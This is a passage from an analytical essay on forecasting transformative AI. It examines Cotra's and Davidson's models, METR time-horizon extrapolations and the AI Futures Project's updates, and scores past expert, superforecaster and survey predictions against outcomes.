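Judging by the arithmetic, only very large changes to the biological estimates would move the model's date by decades, though Sarma and colleagues think the model is most sensitive to these estimates and that modest changes can be enough. Carlsmith's main range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude. If a larger network needs proportionally more data, that becomes eight orders of magnitude in training compute, or about 14 years at Cotra's growth rate and eight years at the later one. Moving the date by several decades takes roughly the full range of published brain estimates, which is sixteen orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

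Critics had noticed some of this early. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs, and pointed out that little work had gone into the input for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values instead of distributions. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He thought that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something faster first.

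Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. The later data test only half of her model. They show that effective compute grew faster than she expected, but not whether transformative AI requires twelve orders of magnitude more of it. Alexander calls the 2050s implausible because they differ from current opinion, which could also be wrong.

### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, people do all the research until transformative AI arrives. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, lets AI take over research tasks along the way. A simple version of the reasoning starts from the share f of research work that AI can do. If AI does its share in almost no time and researchers move to the remaining work, research speeds up by a factor of

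1 / (1 − f)

which is 1.25 when AI does 20% of the work, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Faster research makes algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share. Early automation has little effect on the pace, and most of the acceleration comes when only a few tasks still need people.

Davidson's model also tracks falling hardware costs and how well AI can substitute for human researchers. Its main output is the length of "takeoff", the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Under a wide range of assumptions, AI goes from slightly speeding up research to being able to fully replace researchers in only a few years. The feedback moved the median date from 2053 in the earlier model to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030, so correcting the inputs moved the date more than adding the feedback had.

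Sarma and colleagues note that the result depends mainly on how fast AI takes over research tasks and whether it ever takes over all of them, and both inputs are very uncertain. If some 10% of the work always needs people, the formula above never exceeds 10. They also point out that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model, although both have influenced policy discussion for years. Many algorithmic improvements are now trade secrets, so outsiders can't easily update the input that mattered most.

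### From 12 hours to a working month

Extending the trend in time horizons avoids the brain altogether. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to grow 14-fold, which takes

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

If each doubling takes 89 days, the doublings end in January 2027. If each takes four months, they end in May 2027, and if each takes seven months, in spring 2028. These dates also depend on the starting point, which is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for this model runs from 5 to 66 hours.

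| Starting point in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 1.3 | June 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 5 hours (bottom of the interval) | 5.1 | May 2027 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| About 1 hour (80% horizon) | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

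The choice of success rate moves the date by more than a year if the time horizon doubles every four months, and by two years if it doubles every seven. The dates in the top row have passed or nearly passed, but METR's suite has too few long tasks to confirm a month-long horizon.

To get from a date for month-long tasks, even a reliable one, to a date for transformative AI, a forecaster needs three more assumptions. The first is that the horizon is also rising for other kinds of work, or that AI which can do software and research will soon learn the rest. This is needed because METR's tasks are well-defined software and research problems, while the economy also depends on negotiation, physical work and jobs where nobody can specify the goal in advance. The second is that succeeding half the time is good enough, or that higher reliability will follow quickly. The third is that the work can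 be divided into pieces of a month or less. This is probably the safest of the three, since people often change jobs and hand over projects, though someone still has to decide what the pieces are.

Companies then have to adopt the systems. Developers adopted AI coding assistants widely within one to four years, but medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Sarma and colleagues mention the argument that sufficiently capable AI could help solve the problems that slow its own adoption, but nobody can test this on today's systems.

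Many forecasters with early dates expect month-long horizons to matter first inside AI companies, where the work is mostly software and research and there are few obstacles to adoption. They expect AI to then speed up AI research, and the resulting systems to handle everything else. This argument requires much less extrapolation from METR's tasks, but it makes the forecast depend on Davidson's feedback loop.

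### An official body's use of the same data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government published in February 2026, extrapolates the trends but does not forecast a date for transformative AI. It starts from 30-minute tasks at an 80% success rate and assumes that task length doubles every seven months. On that basis, AI could complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

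If the horizon was 30 minutes in August 2025, doubling every seven months would bring it to about 95 hours, or 12 working days, by the start of 2030. Doubling every four months would bring it to almost 4,900 hours, more than two working years. METR had published faster rates for recent models by the time the report came out, so the official projection was the more cautious of the two. However, the report warns that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses.

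The compute projection is less careful. The summary says training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text says that present growth would lead to about 3,000 times today's compute. Both figures correspond to fivefold yearly growth, but the first covers three years and the second covers five. A reader who saw only one of them could be wrong about the projected growth by a factor of 25.

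For capabilities in 2030 the report presents four scenarios from the OECD, each with a historical comparison:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks of several hours, unreliably and with much human support | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistance with computer-based work | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
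| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above the human level | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities. That suits a government that has to prepare for several outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts this way. But no outcome in 2030 could show the scenarios to be wrong, and they hardly help someone who has to choose between preparing for the second and preparing for the fourth.

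### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, commits to dates and revises them every few months. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The group later added a note that 2027 had been the single most likely year in its forecasts and that its medians were somewhat later, as happens when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Many readers had taken the most likely year for the whole forecast.

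Since December 2025 the group's model has forecast when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder would take. The group acknowledges two serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply horizons will accelerate as effective compute grows, and different assumptions lead to very different dates.

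In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other, which they trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

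uplift − 1 = (present uplift − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where t is the time from now and d the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for an automated coder. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time, counting from August 2026.

| Inputs | Doublings | Automated coder |
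|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 32x needed, as in the group's full model | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | spring 2030 |

Present uplift makes the largest difference of any input, although it sounds like the easiest to measure. The 4x figure comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and the 1.04x figure is the low end of a METR study that METR considers biased downwards. Programmers are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

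The doubling time rests on similar evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, a doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo chose five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The surveys are weak evidence for a growth rate because the 1.25x is a median among selected heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean, apparently from a different kind of sample.

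The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. Eli Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs. Sarma and colleagues rate the shift towards earlier dates as highly robust, but any specific date as low in robustness, because no method has a track record and small changes to the inputs greatly affect the dates.

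The published dates have moved a good deal within a year.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |

The superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The April revision in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median by about as much as Kokotajlo's. The update estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, much faster than METR's original estimate of seven months. The August revision introduced new methods but moved the dates only slightly earlier.

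The group's members also adjust the model's results. Brendan Halstead lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, mainly to allow for factors the model leaves out. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He likewise chose 2030 for a similar milestone in place of December 2028, the date from the model behind *AI 2027*, and he now thinks 2030 was the better answer. One member of the AI Futures Project attributed Kokotajlo's earlier date for an automated coder to some technical reasons and a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading.

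November's change was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the 80% is a share on a logarithmic scale, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although three months earlier the group had judged overall progress to be slower than in the scenario.

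However, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3x to 3x. The same calculation then gives anything from 1.2x to 2.4x for the contribution of AI, and the low end would hardly justify a new forecast. The estimate covers one company, and the group published its post in a hurry and warned of possible errors. The direction of the update seems reasonable, but moving the forecast by a year or more on one such estimate shows that the previous date had little support.

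Since August the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. If companies or governments deliberately slowed development, the forecast events would happen later, but the forecasts would not be wrong. Quoting the dates as predictions of what will actually happen is misleading unless that condition is stated.

### Whether the trends will bend

These forecasts all depend on the trends continuing, or changing in a way the forecaster can specify. The case for faster progress is that AI now helps to build AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what happens next, and academics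 were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The interviewers found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for authors who wrote about self-improving AI, so the group probably takes the idea more seriously than the field does.

If ideas get harder to find as fast as AI adds research effort, progress speeds up and then settles at a higher rate. Acceleration sustains itself only if each gain produces enough extra research to bring the next gain sooner. A September 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was not yet that strong. This is compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, since progress can run at twice its old speed without continuing to accelerate.

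The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters put the chance at 8%, rising to only 18% if AI came to outperform people on month-long research projects.

The argument for slower progress is that the inputs may become harder to scale. The largest training runs cost about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, so fivefold yearly growth will soon require sums that investors will provide only if revenue keeps up. Training language models may use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. The philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 as growth in compute becomes harder to sustain. Even the AI Futures Project assumes that compute and research staff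 will grow more slowly in later years, which is one reason its distributions have a long tail.

We can roughly estimate how much such changes would matter by assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. Training compute now grows about 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x, while time horizons double every four months.

| What changes | Growth of effective compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time for 3.8 doublings |
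|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15x | 4 months | 15 months |
| Compute growth falls to 2x | 6x | 6 months | 23 months |
| Algorithmic progress runs twice as fast (9x) | 45x | 2.8 months | 11 months |
| Both | 18x | 3.7 months | 14 months |

If both sides are right, the trend in time horizons could look almost unchanged while its causes changed completely, so a straight line on METR's chart would be poor evidence that nothing had happened. The last row may be too optimistic, because part of the algorithmic gain seems to depend on larger training runs and would shrink if compute growth slowed.

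Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the share of AI research that AI systems do, since this would give the earliest sign that progress is speeding up. They also caution that companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace, so a rising share does not by itself mean faster progress. Outsiders can see little of this because the best evidence is in the companies' own records. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable coding and research systems for their own use.

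## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

It is too early to check forecasts of transformative AI, but many shorter-term predictions by the same forecasters can now be checked. These forecasters include AI researchers, superforecasters, and people who expect very capable AI within a few years.

### Six tasks from the survey of AI researchers

ESPAI asks respondents when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and the table shows the dates by which they gave a 50% chance of this. The 2016 dates are medians compiled by Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, from respondents who named years for given probabilities. The 2023 dates are approximate because Grace and colleagues published most of them only as a chart. They also combine answers to both versions of the question, so small differences between the columns mean little.

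| Task | 2016 round | 2023 round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a simple Python program from a specification and examples | 2026 | earliest of the 39 tasks | done by February 2023, on a generous reading |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | early 2025 | by 2033 | no well-known demonstration |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | late 2020s | disputable |
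| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2046 | about 2030 | disputable |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | early 2030s | late 2025 |
| Fine-tune a language model without help | not asked | by 2028 | probably by the end of 2025 |

The Putnam forecast from 2016 was about 26 years too late, and the 2023 forecast was still at least five years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, in which the best human score was 90. The model was not tested under competition conditions, but the survey question requires only performance as good as the best entrants'.

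Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, respondents' average expected wait, excluding extreme answers, fell by 2.9 years for the Putnam, 2.6 for the Top 40 song, 2.5 for the Python program and 1.6 for Go. None of these four changes is statistically significant, but the six-year drop for bestselling fiction is. The separate 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* had already put the bestseller at 2034. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2059 as the bestseller date from the 2016 survey, 13 years later than Levermore's median from the same survey, so the date reported for a past forecast depends on how someone summarises the answers.

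AI had beaten the best Go players by 2017, but the survey's Go milestone limits training to about as many games as a top player has played. The survey's notes estimate that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and the champion Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life, so a program would have to learn from about 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo did. Few laboratories have much reason to try this now that programs trained without the limit are superhuman. The milestone only has to be feasible, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't settle whether it has been met.

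The Python task is to write quicksort, a standard sorting program, given only a specification and several examples of sorted lists. Language models write quicksort easily, but their training data contains many copies of it. Levermore counted the task as done, while Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought the method did not meet the conditions.

The song only has to be "good enough to reach" a chart, and actually reaching one also takes marketing and luck. In November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, but a few thousand sales can be enough to do that. The forecasts also differed depending on the question. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of ten years, while those asked for the probability within ten years gave 27.5%.

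The evidence on fine-tuning comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research problems, one of which is to fine-tune GPT-2. By the end of 2025, the best model scored higher on average than human experts. However, RE-Bench supplies starting code, whereas the survey allows only a one-sentence description of the task.

### Scoring the 2016 round

In February 2023, six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore scored all 32 of its narrow tasks. He treated the forecasts as if only 5.5 years had passed, to allow for the year a laboratory may take to build a system. He judged that AI had done ten of the tasks, with a 90% interval of seven to fifteen.

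Respondents had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being done by then, and AI had done four of them: grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists, answering factual questions and winning at poker. The four it had not done were folding laundry and three video-game tasks. AI had also done six of the 24 tasks that respondents had given less than an even chance, and five of those six involved language or code. Respondents had overestimated progress in robotics and video games and underestimated progress in language and code.

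Levermore summarised the result with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability of an event and what happened, counting 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore rounded each probability to 10%, 50% or 90%. Six tasks happened despite a 10% forecast, and each adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the total. Together they account for 4.86 of the total of 6.80, which is divided by the 32 tasks to give 0.21.

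He concluded that the experts had done fairly well. The score would have been about 0.27 if every forecast had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times closer. But a forecaster who gave each of the 32 tasks a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI had done, would also have scored 0.21. This comparison is harsh, because nobody knew that share in advance, but it suggests that the researchers were better at judging how much AI would achieve overall than which tasks would come first.

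The researchers had some idea of which tasks would be completed sooner. When Levermore randomly swapped their forecasts between tasks, the score was 0.31 (lower is better), although the average over all possible swaps would be about 0.27. On Stein-Perlman's stricter reading, neither the sorting task nor the Python task had been completed. The researchers' score then improves to 0.19, but a forecaster who gives every task the same probability also improves to 0.19.

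Levermore checked the survey early, when the 50% dates for only nine of the 32 tasks had passed (eight with his one-year allowance). By the summer of 2026, the dates for 28 had passed. Scoring the survey again would now be much more informative, although someone would have to settle the disputes about wording first.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. In its best-known result, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Those forecasts cannot be checked for decades, but the participants also forecast nearer events, including when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

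Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups had also thought language models were unlikely to score as high as they did on several standard benchmarks by mid-2025.

Events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one such surprise doesn't prove that someone forecasts badly. Several surprises in the same direction are more worrying, though these all had much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. The domain experts did better than the superforecasters on the olympiad, giving what happened a probability of 8.6% rather than 2.3%, or about 3.7 times as high. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts somewhat more on questions about AI and mathematics, but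 applying the same factor to their views on extinction would be hard to justify.

### A standing panel of experts

The institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and planned to survey it monthly for three years. The panel's more than 300 experts include computer scientists, people in industry and economists in about equal numbers, and a larger group who work on policy. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public the same questions. Respondents explain their reasoning, and the institute publishes the criteria for deciding each question so that it can later check whose forecasts were accurate.

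Most of the early questions concern 2030 or 2040, but at least one forecast already looks too slow. In the first waves, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizons are harder to judge. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes

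log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings

in a little over eight months, or one doubling every seven months. That is METR's original long-run rate. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

The experts gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. At the rate they forecast for 2026, AI would reach that horizon around September 2027. Either they expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or they did not check their two answers against each other. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037; the superforecasters were more consistent than the experts. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so many panelists had probably answered without seeing that result.

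METR would have difficulty verifying an eight-hour horizon at 80% success with the tasks it had at the time. METR's 2025 paper found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which would put the 50% horizon at 32 to 48 hours, well beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

In the same survey, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.5 × 0.8), and would not reach 50% until some years after that. The definition is also demanding, since AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical, and most panelists must agree that it does.

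The institute had to correct one of its first LEAP results. It had described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. A reader on the EA Forum pointed out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match to reality, not how probable each scenario was.

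The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability that the scenario wins the vote. Someone who is certain that 70% of the panel will choose moderate progress and 30% rapid progress would answer "30%" for the rapid scenario, while giving it no chance of winning. A probability can't be recovered from such an answer. The institute specialises in eliciting forecasts, but it had misread its own question. To its credit, it changed its report within weeks, in November 2025. The corrected report says that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

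### People who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. The benchmarks in the survey test machine-learning research, programming, hacking, ordinary computer use and mathematics. The 421 people who answered had very short timelines, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes them as mostly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety.

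| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain as a share of the forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

These are good forecasts. The median was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, even though the scores had to rise a long way in a year. The largest error was on Cybench, where some forecasters thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and newer models might have scored higher.

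SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the forecasters were too optimistic. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained this, because earlier analyses had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI's later audit implied that the highest achievable score was about 84%, so the forecast of 88% may have been too high more because of faulty problems than because the forecasters overestimated the models.

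The forecasters did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The combined figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also assumed that revenue would grow two to three times in a year, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the higher starting figure, and revenue actually grew 4.8 times.

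By contrast, they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2% to do so, and about 0.6% did.

Four more questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The forecasters gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion. The Brier score for the other three is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

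Staff of the AI Futures Project also took part. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. These are strong results, but they cover only staff who chose to publish their names with their forecasts. The staff's worst errors were on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, where they expected more progress than occurred.

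The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September and called them "substantially vindicated". A commenter replied that the scenario had been published only in April. Progress that the scenario expected in four months had therefore taken five, which is 80% of the predicted pace, and some scores were still a few points short.

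The scenario's forecasters later graded themselves more severely. They estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, and later raised the figure to about 75%. If progress stayed at 65%, an event the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029, or at the end of 2028 if progress stayed at 75%. These dates are not forecasts, because the scenario assumes that AI speeds up AI research, and one early year hardly tests that assumption.

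### Who was wrong, and by how much

| Forecasters | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | 8 of 32 tasks at least 50% likely by the check | 4 of the 8 done, plus 6 others | mixed |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Putnam in 2051 | late 2025 | about 26 years too late |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% for olympiad gold | gold standard in July 2025 | too slow |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% for the same | same | too slow |
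| AI Digest forecasters, 2024–25 | five benchmark scores | one lower, four higher | small |
| AI Digest forecasters, 2024–25 | revenue of $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low by almost half |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, 2025 | pace of progress in 2025 | about 65% of it | too fast |

Most of the large errors were underestimates of AI progress, especially in mathematics. *AI 2027* is the main exception. It overestimated progress, but its error was smaller than those of the 2016 and 2022 forecasters on mathematics. These results don't by themselves show that people with short timelines forecast better.

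The comparison isn't fair, though. *AI 2027* made predictions a few months ahead and was written after reasoning models had appeared, while the researchers of 2016 were predicting decades ahead, before the Transformer was published. Forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, and the best-known misses are well known because they were so bad. The 2016 researchers were too optimistic about laundry.

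Leaders of AI companies have made some of the boldest predictions, but these are difficult to include here. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. That did not happen on any ordinary reading, as the best models still failed about half of METR's tasks that take a skilled person five hours. But the prediction can't be scored, because "increasingly likely" gives no probability.

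### Short-term accuracy and distant dates

The AI Futures Project observed that survey forecasters with a median HLMI date of 2030 had been about right on benchmarks, and wrote that this "would naively indicate" that AI was roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. That inference is weak because, in the same survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though not significantly so.

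The more two forecasters' predictions of a result differ, the more that result should change our confidence in one relative to the other. If one expects HLMI in 2030 and the other in 2060, but both expect 40% on FrontierMath, a score of 40.7% supports them equally. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is what they think benchmark scores mean for progress towards HLMI, and accurate forecasts of the scores cannot settle that.

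A year of results also provides less evidence than the number of questions suggests. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tested many of the same models, and scores on them rise together. A correct guess that reasoning models would improve quickly could therefore be enough to do well on all five.

Forecasts that HLMI will arrive early can be checked sooner than forecasts that it will arrive late. Suppose one person gives HLMI a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10%, as the 2023 survey did. If HLMI hasn't arrived by then, the second person will have assigned 90% to that outcome and the first 50%, a ratio of 1.8 in favour of the second. That is modest evidence, and it doesn't show whether the second person's 50% date should be 2047 or 2080. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades.

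A fair test would put the same questions to people with short and long timelines on the same day, and ask for full probability distributions. The organisers would publish their rules for deciding each question in advance, including what to do if a benchmark turns out to be faulty. Each forecaster would be compared with a simple extrapolation of the trend, because anyone can look accurate while a trend continues. The questions would also cover the points the two sides disagree on, such as how much unsupervised work companies hand to AI, how fast revenue grows, and whether progress on messy tasks keeps up with progress on tidy ones.

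LEAP meets several of these conditions. It surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, covers adoption as well as capability, and records people's reasons. But the institute plans to end it in 2028, long before most of the panelists' dates for AGI, so it can only show which of them forecast the late 2020s accurately.
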